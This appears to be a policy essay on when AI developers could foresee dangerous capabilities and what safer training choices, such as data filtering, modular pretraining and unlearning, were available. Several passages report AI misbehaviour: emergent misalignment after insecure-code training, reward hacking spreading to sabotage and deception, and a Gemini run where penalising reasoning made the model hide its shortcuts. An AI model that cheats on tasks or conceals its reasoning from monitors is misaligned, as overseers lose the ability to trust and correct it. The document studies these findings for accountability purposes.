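A score that gives partial credit could rise steadily from one model to the next while an all-or-nothing score stayed near zero for years and then shot up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules.

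A developer that had tested the individual steps of an attack could have foreseen the jump in its model's ability to complete whole attacks, which weakens the excuse of surprise. A company that knew its model had gone from 80% to 90% on each step should not have been surprised when the next model could complete most attacks. The jump is still dangerous, because what matters to someone whose network is attacked is whether the whole attack works.

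### Forecasting a particular ability

Forecasts of single abilities have had some success. OpenAI predicted how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, although it acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a specific task, which brought out the ability earlier than it would otherwise have appeared. They could then predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which gives developers a useful but short warning.

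Much of the recent work forecasts general progress instead. One popular measure, from METR, is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) describe METR's finding that this length had been doubling every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year. Someone who planned on the older rate would have expected an increase of about 3.3 times in one year and 11 times in two, whereas the newer rate would bring a hundredfold increase in two years. A commenter on the post also noticed that the length of tasks models complete half the time and the length they complete 80% of the time used to grow together but had started to diverge. This matters because an attacker may need a model that works reliably.

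A developer has better information than these public trends provide, because it knows what it is training for. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when frontier companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and gives them five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on that kind of work. If so, a company's list of practice tasks, which it has before training begins, is a good guide to which abilities will improve fastest.

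### How a trend can mislead

Even a smooth trend can break. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI produced for METR on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Anyone who had extended the old line at the end of 2025 would have expected the following year's improvement to take about seven years.

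The nearly flat loss line before 2026 was also misleading, because a developer that watched only its loss would have missed most of what its models were learning to do. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and thezvi concludes that nearly all its progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

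Then, when loss did start falling quickly, broad capability indexes showed no matching break. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, so benchmark scores can rise without much change in loss. Some of the break in loss may also be measurement error, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has cautioned, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on little text.

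OpenAI may not have been surprised by the break in the trend. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains it. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved its problems, and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this only as a default explanation that any alternative would have to improve on. If it is right, OpenAI was expecting a break that took outsiders by surprise. A developer should not be able to defend itself by citing a public trend that its own plans had already made obsolete.

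Industry-wide trends can also mislead a single company because companies speed up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the industry's acceleration that year was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one-off doubling of its pace only in late 2025. Anthropic would have misjudged its own next model if it had relied on the industry average.

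### Training decisions with unexpected effects

Some effects of training are harder to predict than an improvement in skill, because they change what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. The clearest example is the insecure-code experiment that Singhal cites, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code that didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave essentially none. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the examples said they wanted the same insecure code for a security class.

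Betley's team also tested whether the result was foreseeable. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones very surprising. So a company that accidentally produced this effect in 2024 would have had a good excuse, but that excuse would no longer hold in 2026. It would be especially weak if the company knew that its training tasks rewarded cheating, because Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on coding exercises could also lead a model to engage in sabotage and deception.

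Google's experience with written reasoning is a different kind of surprise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not feed into any product. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the hidden ones roughly quadrupled while the openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the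 model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Google did not foresee the mistake, but it could have foreseen the effect. In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment in which a model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to cheat without saying so. An assessor would therefore ask when the Google run took place and whether anyone had checked what the penalty applied to. Anthropic made a similar error with its scoring code, so whoever trains the next model can more easily anticipate the mistake.

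Developers can also be wrong about which stage of training matters. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and it does not claim that the result holds for other companies' models. Still, the result is a reason to believe a developer that says it was looking for a problem at the wrong stage.

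### When surprise stops being an excuse

If a copy of a model saved partway through training can suddenly break into a test network, the developer can no longer say that the ability is unexpected. The developer can change the remaining exercises, restrict who may use the model, or stop training. Continuing is a new training choice, made with more knowledge than the original one, however much money the developer has already spent.

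Earlier models and published warnings can make a capability foreseeable. If the previous model completed a tenth of the test attacks, its maker has to expect that more training of the same kind will raise that figure. A competitor's research can also serve as a warning, since companies read each other's research closely.

If assessors counted only what a developer actually knew, developers that tested more would have more to answer for, and the safest course for their lawyers would be to discourage testing. Assessors should therefore count what the developer would have learned from reasonable tests, which is consistent with Thompson's view that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

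It is harder to say how much testing is reasonable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and a developer that knows this can't rely on it completely. Companies have already accepted this in practice. Bengio and colleagues note that several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

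### A test with dates

The best way to judge foreseeability is to ask about it separately at each point where the developer could have changed course.

| Date | What to ask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Did the developer want the ability, or choose tasks likely to teach it? | Targets, task counts, the previous model's results, forecasts, research published by then |
| Mid-training | What could the saved copies do, and how did that compare with the forecast? | Test results, alerts from monitoring, staff messages |
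| Before internal use | What could the model do with the tools that staff were about to give it? | Tests with those tools and with refusals removed, escapes from test environments |
| Before release | What had happened inside the company, and who was about to gain the ability? | Incident logs, outside tests, misuse scenarios, the sign-off |

For each date, the assessor should decide whether the developer knew, ought to have known, or could not reasonably have known. The answers will often differ. Suppose a company's last model completed 11% of ten-step test attacks, and the company expects the next one to complete 20%. The new model completes 35% halfway through training and 60% before staff start using it. The company foresaw some of the ability at the start and underestimated the rest, which may be an honest mistake. By the halfway point, it knew its forecast was wrong. If it then gave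 the model to hundreds of employees with live internet access and no new precautions, its earlier underestimate would be irrelevant. An inquiry into whether Anthropic expected Mythos Preview's skill at hacking can use the same dates.

### Hindsight

Anyone applying this test will already know the outcome, and that changes how they read the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that different outcomes had occurred. People tended to rate whichever outcome they had heard as having been more likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

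In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Another group read that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. A court that hears California's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable will, like the second group, already know what happened.

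Hindsight distorts judgments about AI models most when someone searches old messages for warnings, because in a large company somebody will have predicted almost everything. If an employee wrote that a model could hack a bank, the email looks damning after a bank has been hacked, but it is weaker evidence if the same employee had said so about the last six models and been wrong each time. An assessor should ask for the warnings that proved wrong as well as the one that proved right.

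Reading the file in date order helps, especially if the assessor writes down a judgment at each date before opening later documents. For a serious case, the assessor could also borrow the method Betley's team used. The assessor would give experts who have not heard about the incident the planning records and a list of abilities the model might have gained, and ask how likely each one is. If they rank the ability it actually gained near the top, the developer should have foreseen it. Such experts may be hard to find after a famous incident, so it would be better to collect forecasts before training starts.

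## Asking whether a safer training choice was available

A developer that saw a dangerous ability coming may still have had no good way to avoid it. American product liability law addresses this with the reasonable alternative design test. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The injured person usually has to show that such an alternative existed but doesn't have to build one, because an expert can testify that it was practical when the maker sold the product.

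A safer alternative must have been available when the developer trained its model, so a method first published in July 2026 is weak evidence against a developer that trained its model in 2025. The alternative also has to keep what people bought the product for. A car with a fixed roof is safer in a rollover than a convertible, but it isn't an alternative for buyers who want an open top. Similarly, a model that knows no biology isn't an alternative for customers who want help with biology.

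A competitor's product can be good proof that an alternative was practical. In April 2022, four months before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 after filtering explicit images out of the training data. OpenAI also kept the weights private, screened prompts and finished images, and had a system for suspending suspicious users. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of real people. So there was a safer way to offer an image generator, though it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

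A developer's options differ in how late it can choose them and how well they still work if other people get the weights.

| Option | What the developer does | Latest time to choose it | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes material before the model learns from it | Before pretraining | Others can teach the model the missing material, at some cost |
| Leaving out practice tasks | Drops some reinforcement learning environments | During post-training | Others can add their own tasks |
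| Removable modules | Confines a subject to extra parts of the network | Before pretraining | Similar to filtering, if the developer deletes the modules first |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose an ability | Before release | A little further training can restore the ability |
| Separate versions | Gives the fuller model only to vetted users | Before release, but earlier if the versions are to differ in knowledge | Protects only if the fuller version stays private |
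| Stopping or delaying | Halts training or holds the model back | Before release | No further effect |

### Filtering text

Filtering training data takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which kept small models from learning threat-related biology, added less than 1% to the computation used in training, mostly because a simple word search handled most of the filtering. The larger drawback is the loss of any useful knowledge removed along with the dangerous material.

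Anthropic tried something similar with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers used a small language model to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 points out of 8.7). Scores for general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code didn't fall significantly. A stricter threshold mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

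A third is a modest gain, and the unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge to begin with. The study also shows that choosing a filter is hard. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and a version based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they used that version as a second filter on real data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons test than the unfiltered one. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. They didn't test whether further training could restore the missing knowledge.

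OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, was less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused the weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well on general tests and, after OpenAI had trained the refusals out of both, on biology. The paper concludes that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

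This is weak evidence against filtering in general. Halving a dataset is much less thorough than removing it, since a model can still learn a technique from twenty descriptions instead of forty. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the older weapons filters, and the two products may have differed in other ways. The comparison is better evidence against crediting developers for filters they mention in a model card without showing what the filters did.

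More precise filters may preserve more useful knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's study both removed whole documents, but dangerous and harmless material often appear on the same page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes models trained on text in which a small classifier had marked individual words and word-pieces. The experimenters used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related biology. In the largest models, removing whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient at teaching medicine, while removing individual words made it 7,000 times less efficient. The models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology, but their performance in other subjects did not measurably change.

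The same experiments addressed a common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it was never trained on. After refusal training, the models whose training data had only individual words filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they still answered ordinary questions. The model whose data had whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would have made it irritating to use.

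### Filtering images and genomes

Filtering training data is harder when a model can combine permitted material into a forbidden output. An image generator trained on separate images of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, even if its developer removed every illegal image. Child-safety organisations have therefore recommended removing images of children from datasets that contain adult content, and several large companies have pledged to follow such recommendations.

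Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether that would work. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden image. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in a dataset. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of pictures in a dataset of billions. They then trained image generators on filtered data and measured how many attempts it took to get the stand-in image. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

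1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, for example, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is 93%. A filter that makes each attempt unlikely to succeed may therefore give little protection when an attempt takes a few seconds. Creţu and colleagues found that at most twelve prompts were enough to produce the stand-in image with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Even with a perfect filter, anyone able to retrain the model could undo the protection.

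The filter also had side effects that its designers might not have predicted. Filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds and drew women and mothers differently. An earlier experiment suggested that removing all people from the data does stop a model from drawing children, but few customers want an image generator that can't draw people. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for removing images of children give limited protection when a model's weights are private and none when they are public. Developers should still remove illegal images, since nobody has a legitimate use for them.

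Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, shows a similar problem in biology. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute, left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of the training data to reduce the risk of misuse. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that a short, cheap round of further training made the 7-billion-parameter version much better at predicting sequences of the excluded kind. They also found that the model's internal layers contained useful information about viral mutations before any further training, probably because viruses share much with the organisms that stayed in the data.

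Wei and colleagues say that these signals let Evo 2 match ESM2, a model trained without the filter. But ESM2 is a much smaller model that learned from proteins, so the match doesn't show that the filter had no effect on Evo 2. The recovered ability was also weak, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between the predicted and real effects of mutations. Wei and colleagues consider this far too low for reliable malicious use. Leaving the viruses out of the training data was a reasonable precaution, but Evo 2's developers would have been wrong to treat it as permanent.

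### Leaving out practice tasks

A developer can also decline to reward a skill. It might drop the exercises in attacking computers from its reinforcement learning environments, or keep them and reward the model for repairing a flaw without asking it to write a working attack. Dropping tasks saves computing power, but the model misses any defensive or general programming skill they would have taught, and it may still learn to attack computers from ordinary programming.

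Developers have published very little on how much difference this makes, but OpenAI's work on gpt-oss offers some indirect evidence. To imitate a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, Wallace and colleagues took a nearly finished copy of the model and gave it more reinforcement learning. They trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking puzzles from security competitions. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing, but it did worse overall than o3, an older OpenAI model whose weights were private. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model hadn't reached the "High" level of danger in biology or hacking even after this training.

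So practice tasks can improve a skill, but adding them after extensive reinforcement learning didn't make this model an expert. Removing tasks from the original training mixture could have a larger or smaller effect, and only the developer can easily find out which.

### Removable modules and separate versions

Many people need dangerous knowledge for good reasons. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, and give the first only to vetted users. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of training separate frontier models prohibitive. With four sensitive subjects, each either included or left out, a developer would need sixteen models to cover every combination.

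Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method called GRAM that could do this in one training run.

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, a module, to the network for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model reads about virology, say, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the text. Training then mainly adjusts the module and often leaves the general weights frozen.
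3. When the model reads ordinary text, training adjusts the general weights. It occasionally switches on a random module so that the model will work well with any combination of them.
4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module for most customers and keeps it for a vetted laboratory.

Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's ability to predict text on that subject almost as thoroughly as never training on that text. General performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything, and the removal held up about as well as data filtering when an attacker retrained the model. When the team removed the labels from half the data, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, because unlabelled virology text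 still tended to train the virology module.

The method isn't yet a proven alternative for a frontier product. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do for a user. Roland and colleagues also list how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions as an open question. Anthropic hasn't applied the method to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The method may be especially useful for open-weight models, since a developer could delete the modules before publishing. Anthropic described modular training as promising in its July 2026 statement on open weights.

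With an older technique, the developer trains one model on filtered data, then trains a small set of add-on weights, called LoRA adapters, on the missing subject and gives them only to vetted users. In the main tests, adapters performed about as well as GRAM modules, though they interfered with one another when several were active. LoRA dates from 2021, so a developer that trained its model in 2025 could have tried it, even though Roland and colleagues' results came later.

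O'Brien and colleagues suggest an even simpler version for companies that keep their weights private. The company trains the model without the sensitive material and gives trusted users access to a database of it. This works because filtered models can still read and apply information they are given. All of these arrangements depend on checking customers properly and keeping the fuller version from leaking. They are still safer than giving every customer the same model trained on the sensitive material, with different filters on requests, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the ordinary version lacks.

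### Unlearning

If a developer finds an unexpected ability after training, filtering the data would mean training the model again from the start. The developer can instead try to remove the ability from the finished model, which is called unlearning. This usually involves training the model to respond to dangerous material with random or uncertain internal activity and to behave normally on everything else. Unlearning takes far less computing power than pretraining, but it can damage useful knowledge of related subjects.

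Most tests suggest that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it. When Roland and colleagues retrained a model after one such method, it recovered almost to the level of a model that had never unlearned anything. The experiments with medical text tested another method, considered among the best. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual words was much harder to undo than this method, taking about 13 times as much text. Filtering out whole documents was only slightly harder to undo, taking 1.5 times as much. Unlearning also weakened faster than filtering as the models grew.

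Unlearning can still be a sensible extra barrier for a company that keeps its weights private and lets nobody retrain them. A company that sells retraining as a service has less reason to rely on it. Before publishing weights, a developer should treat an unlearned ability as one the model still has.

### Stopping or delaying

A developer can hold a model back even under heavy commercial pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

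Tests of alignment and honesty measure what a model tends to do, so this decision doesn't show that a company will give up an ability it wants. OpenAI treated hacking ability differently. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept the ability and strengthened the safeguards for release.

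Delay costs revenue, leaves expensive chips idle or doing less valuable work, and makes users wait for the model's benefits. Delay alone doesn't change the model, so it only postpones the risk unless the developer uses the time to repair the training, test a safeguard or warn the people who maintain vulnerable software. An assessor should therefore ask what the developer could have done with the time.

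### Will filtering stop being worthwhile?

People who work on filtering disagree about how promising it is. *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, O'Brien, was pleased that Anthropic's study had reached similar results and thinks pretraining research still offers many simple ways to improve safety. Anthropic, however, looked into filtering against chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit, because narrow filters had small effects and broad ones would probably make the model much less useful to scientists.

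Better models could make this problem worse in two ways. First, they can infer missing facts from what they know, as the people who discovered those facts did, and they may need very little to start from. GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training data. Second, they can look things up. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. The sceptics argue that a developer with a monitor good enough to stop its model from finding or working out dangerous information wouldn't need the filter.

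In a discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues reply that removal still helps. A model that has to read a lot of virology before it can answer uses more computing power, and the developer of a closed model can see that material coming in and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. This seems right for closed models, since a monitor that misses some requests will miss fewer if each one gives it more to detect. Monitoring doesn't help with open-weight models, because users can run them without it. But those models also have no other dependable safeguard, so even a partial barrier is worth more there.

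Results from larger models don't settle the dispute, although both sides could cite them. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, the gap between models with and without virology widened as the models grew, and the word-level filter also became more effective. But these results compare filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. As models grow, a filter can set them back by an increasing amount of computing power, and they can still become capable enough to help an attacker.

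Whether filtering was a reasonable alternative therefore depends on what the dangerous task requires. If it requires facts that are hard to find online, a developer of an open-weight model should have a good reason for not filtering them out. If it mostly requires reasoning over public documents, filtering alone won't do much to limit a model that can use a search engine. Filtering is least promising for hacking, where the necessary knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

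### Comparing the cost with the risk

Once an assessor has found a workable alternative, they still have to decide whether the developer should have paid for it. The usual starting point is a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that a precaution is due when

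B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. A precaution seldom removes the whole risk, so it is more accurate to count only the harm it prevents:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it. For a data filter, the burden includes computing power, staff time, any delay, and the value of the useful abilities the filter removes.

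Suppose that filtering a model's biology data would cost $2 million in computing and staff time and remove abilities worth $10 million to legitimate users, for a total burden of $12 million. Without the filter, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The filter reduces that chance by 30%. These figures are invented. The table also shows the same calculation with a probability a hundred times lower.

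| Invented figures | Probability of 1 in 1,000 | Probability of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the filter | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm with the filter | $70 million | $0.7 million |
| Harm prevented | $30 million | $0.3 million |
| Burden of the filter | $12 million | $12 million |
| Is the filter due? | Yes | No |

Comparing a precaution's cost with the whole expected harm, rather than the part it would prevent, would sometimes give the wrong answer. A $50 million filter would seem worthwhile against $100 million of expected harm, even if it would prevent only $30 million of that harm. The 30% is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's filter removed a third of its model's advantage on a multiple-choice test, but it may not prevent a third of attacks.

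The hundredfold change in probability reverses the verdict, and informed people can easily disagree by that much about a catastrophe that has never happened. A developer's expert would choose the lower figure and the victims' expert the higher one. A court can't use the formula to decide which is right, but an assessor can find the probability at which the verdict changes. In the example, the filter is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 2,500. It's easier to argue about whether a risk is above that threshold than to agree on its exact size.

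Uncertainty alone is not a reason to use the lower probability. If an assessor thinks the two probabilities in the table are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the filter prevents about $15 million of expected harm, which is still enough to require it. The higher estimate largely determines the average because it implies so much more harm.

A cheap precaution can be justified without much agreement about the risk. If a developer could reuse an existing filter at a total cost of $300,000, including lost abilities, the filter would be worth it at any risk above 1 in 100,000. It therefore makes sense to ask first about the inexpensive steps a developer skipped. The same arithmetic can also justify too much. If the loss were $10 trillion, the $12 million filter would be required even at the lower probability, and assuming a large enough loss would justify any precaution,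 including never training the model. Anyone who relies on an enormous loss or a tiny probability should have to explain where the number came from.

Rare catastrophes cause another problem, because the company responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. If the developer in the example had only $20 billion, it could never lose more than that in court. The filter would save it an expected $6 million (a 0.03% reduction in risk multiplied by $20 billion) but cost it $12 million if it paid for the filter alone. The threat of a lawsuit after a disaster is therefore not enough to make the developer use the filter, even though the public would be better off if it did.

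## Weighing the benefits of dual-use capability

A filter that removes a dual-use capability also removes its benefits, and that loss can outweigh every other factor in deciding whether to filter. Hospitals need someone to find the flaws in their software, and vaccine researchers need to know how viruses spread. Some developers and advocates of open models cite such benefits to argue that nobody should fault a company for training a dual-use ability, or even ask it to explain why it did.

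### One skill with two uses

Defenders have to find flaws just as attackers do, and they usually have to trigger a flaw to prove it is real. It may therefore be impossible to build a model that can defend networks but not attack them.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example of dual-use capability. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and exploited them. This doesn't prove that finding and exploiting flaws are inseparable skills, since a developer could train each on purpose. Mythos could also chain several flaws into a reliable break-in, which someone repairing software seldom needs to do. But attackers and defenders share much of the same skill, which also overlaps with ordinary programming.

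Biology is more mixed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that major AI companies use, covers designing pieces of DNA, programming a laboratory robot, and evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Leading models match or beat human experts on it. Medical researchers routinely design DNA and program robots, but hardly anyone except attackers and people testing the screening needs to evade it. Some dangerous biological knowledge also consists of specific facts, which O'Brien and colleagues kept out of small models with little effect on general performance.

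Whether a sexual image is abusive depends on consent, which isn't visible in the image. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs the same or nearly the same abilities to make consensual images as to make abusive ones. They add that some jurisdictions probably protect consensual images as free expression. But a developer can leave out sexual imagery altogether and still have a good image generator for most customers.

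| Subject | Do good and bad uses need the same skill? | Can a developer leave the skill out cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Mostly | No, because it overlaps with ordinary programming |
| Biology | Yes for general laboratory work, much less for certain facts about dangerous viruses | Partly |
| Sexual images of adults | Almost entirely | Yes, for most products |
| Sexual images of children | There is no good use | Only partly, because a model can combine permitted material |

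"Inseparable" can therefore mean either that the good use needs the same skill as the bad one, or that the skill comes with general competence whether the developer wants it or not. A developer that has shown only the first has explained why it can't keep the good use without the bad, but not why it kept the skill at all. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should treat limiting capabilities as a goal in its own right, still lists dual-use knowledge among the open problems.

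### Whether safety belongs to the use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a broader objection in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that safety depends on who is using a model and for what, and that the model doesn't have this information. A phishing email tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment, but its text might only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The model that writes it has no access to what is behind the link, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They think the same is true of bioterrorism, since most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. They would therefore rely mostly on defences at the points where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

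If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, regulators would seem to do better by policing applications than by second-guessing how companies train general-purpose models. They have since extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. They also extend it in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), which discusses that summer's attacks by AI agents and presents their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

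O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. Developers seem to agree in practice. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by the research institute GovAI, surveys companies' measures at both levels, from filtering training data to monitoring customers.

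EU law also considers both intended use and capabilities. Kierans and colleagues explain that the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use. It classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its capabilities are advanced enough, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The incidents of summer 2026 are awkward for anyone who would regulate only applications. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the harm happened during research and testing, before any outsider had the models, so there was no application to regulate. The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, though, and presents the argument as weaker for accidents.

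Even for misuse, the phishing example is only a reason to doubt refusals, because it shows that a model often can't distinguish good requests from bad ones. The developer can still decide whether the model learns the skill and who may use it, and those decisions matter more if refusals are unreliable. They are easy for email, because nearly everyone who wants help with an email is harmless and one bad message does limited damage, but much harder for instructions for making a virus.

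Narayanan and Kapoor think developers are morally obliged to bear some of the costs of misuse because they keep the profits from good uses, but see no legal way to make them do so. They also accept that child abuse images are harmful in any context, and that refusing to draw any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off.

### What a model adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Narayanan and many co-authors proposed measuring the danger of releasing a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. They found that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make intimate images of people without their consent.

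The finding about software is now out of date. Mythos could do things in April 2026 that no automated tool could do in 2024, and *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months. Assessments of marginal risk are useful, but they go out of date as models improve.

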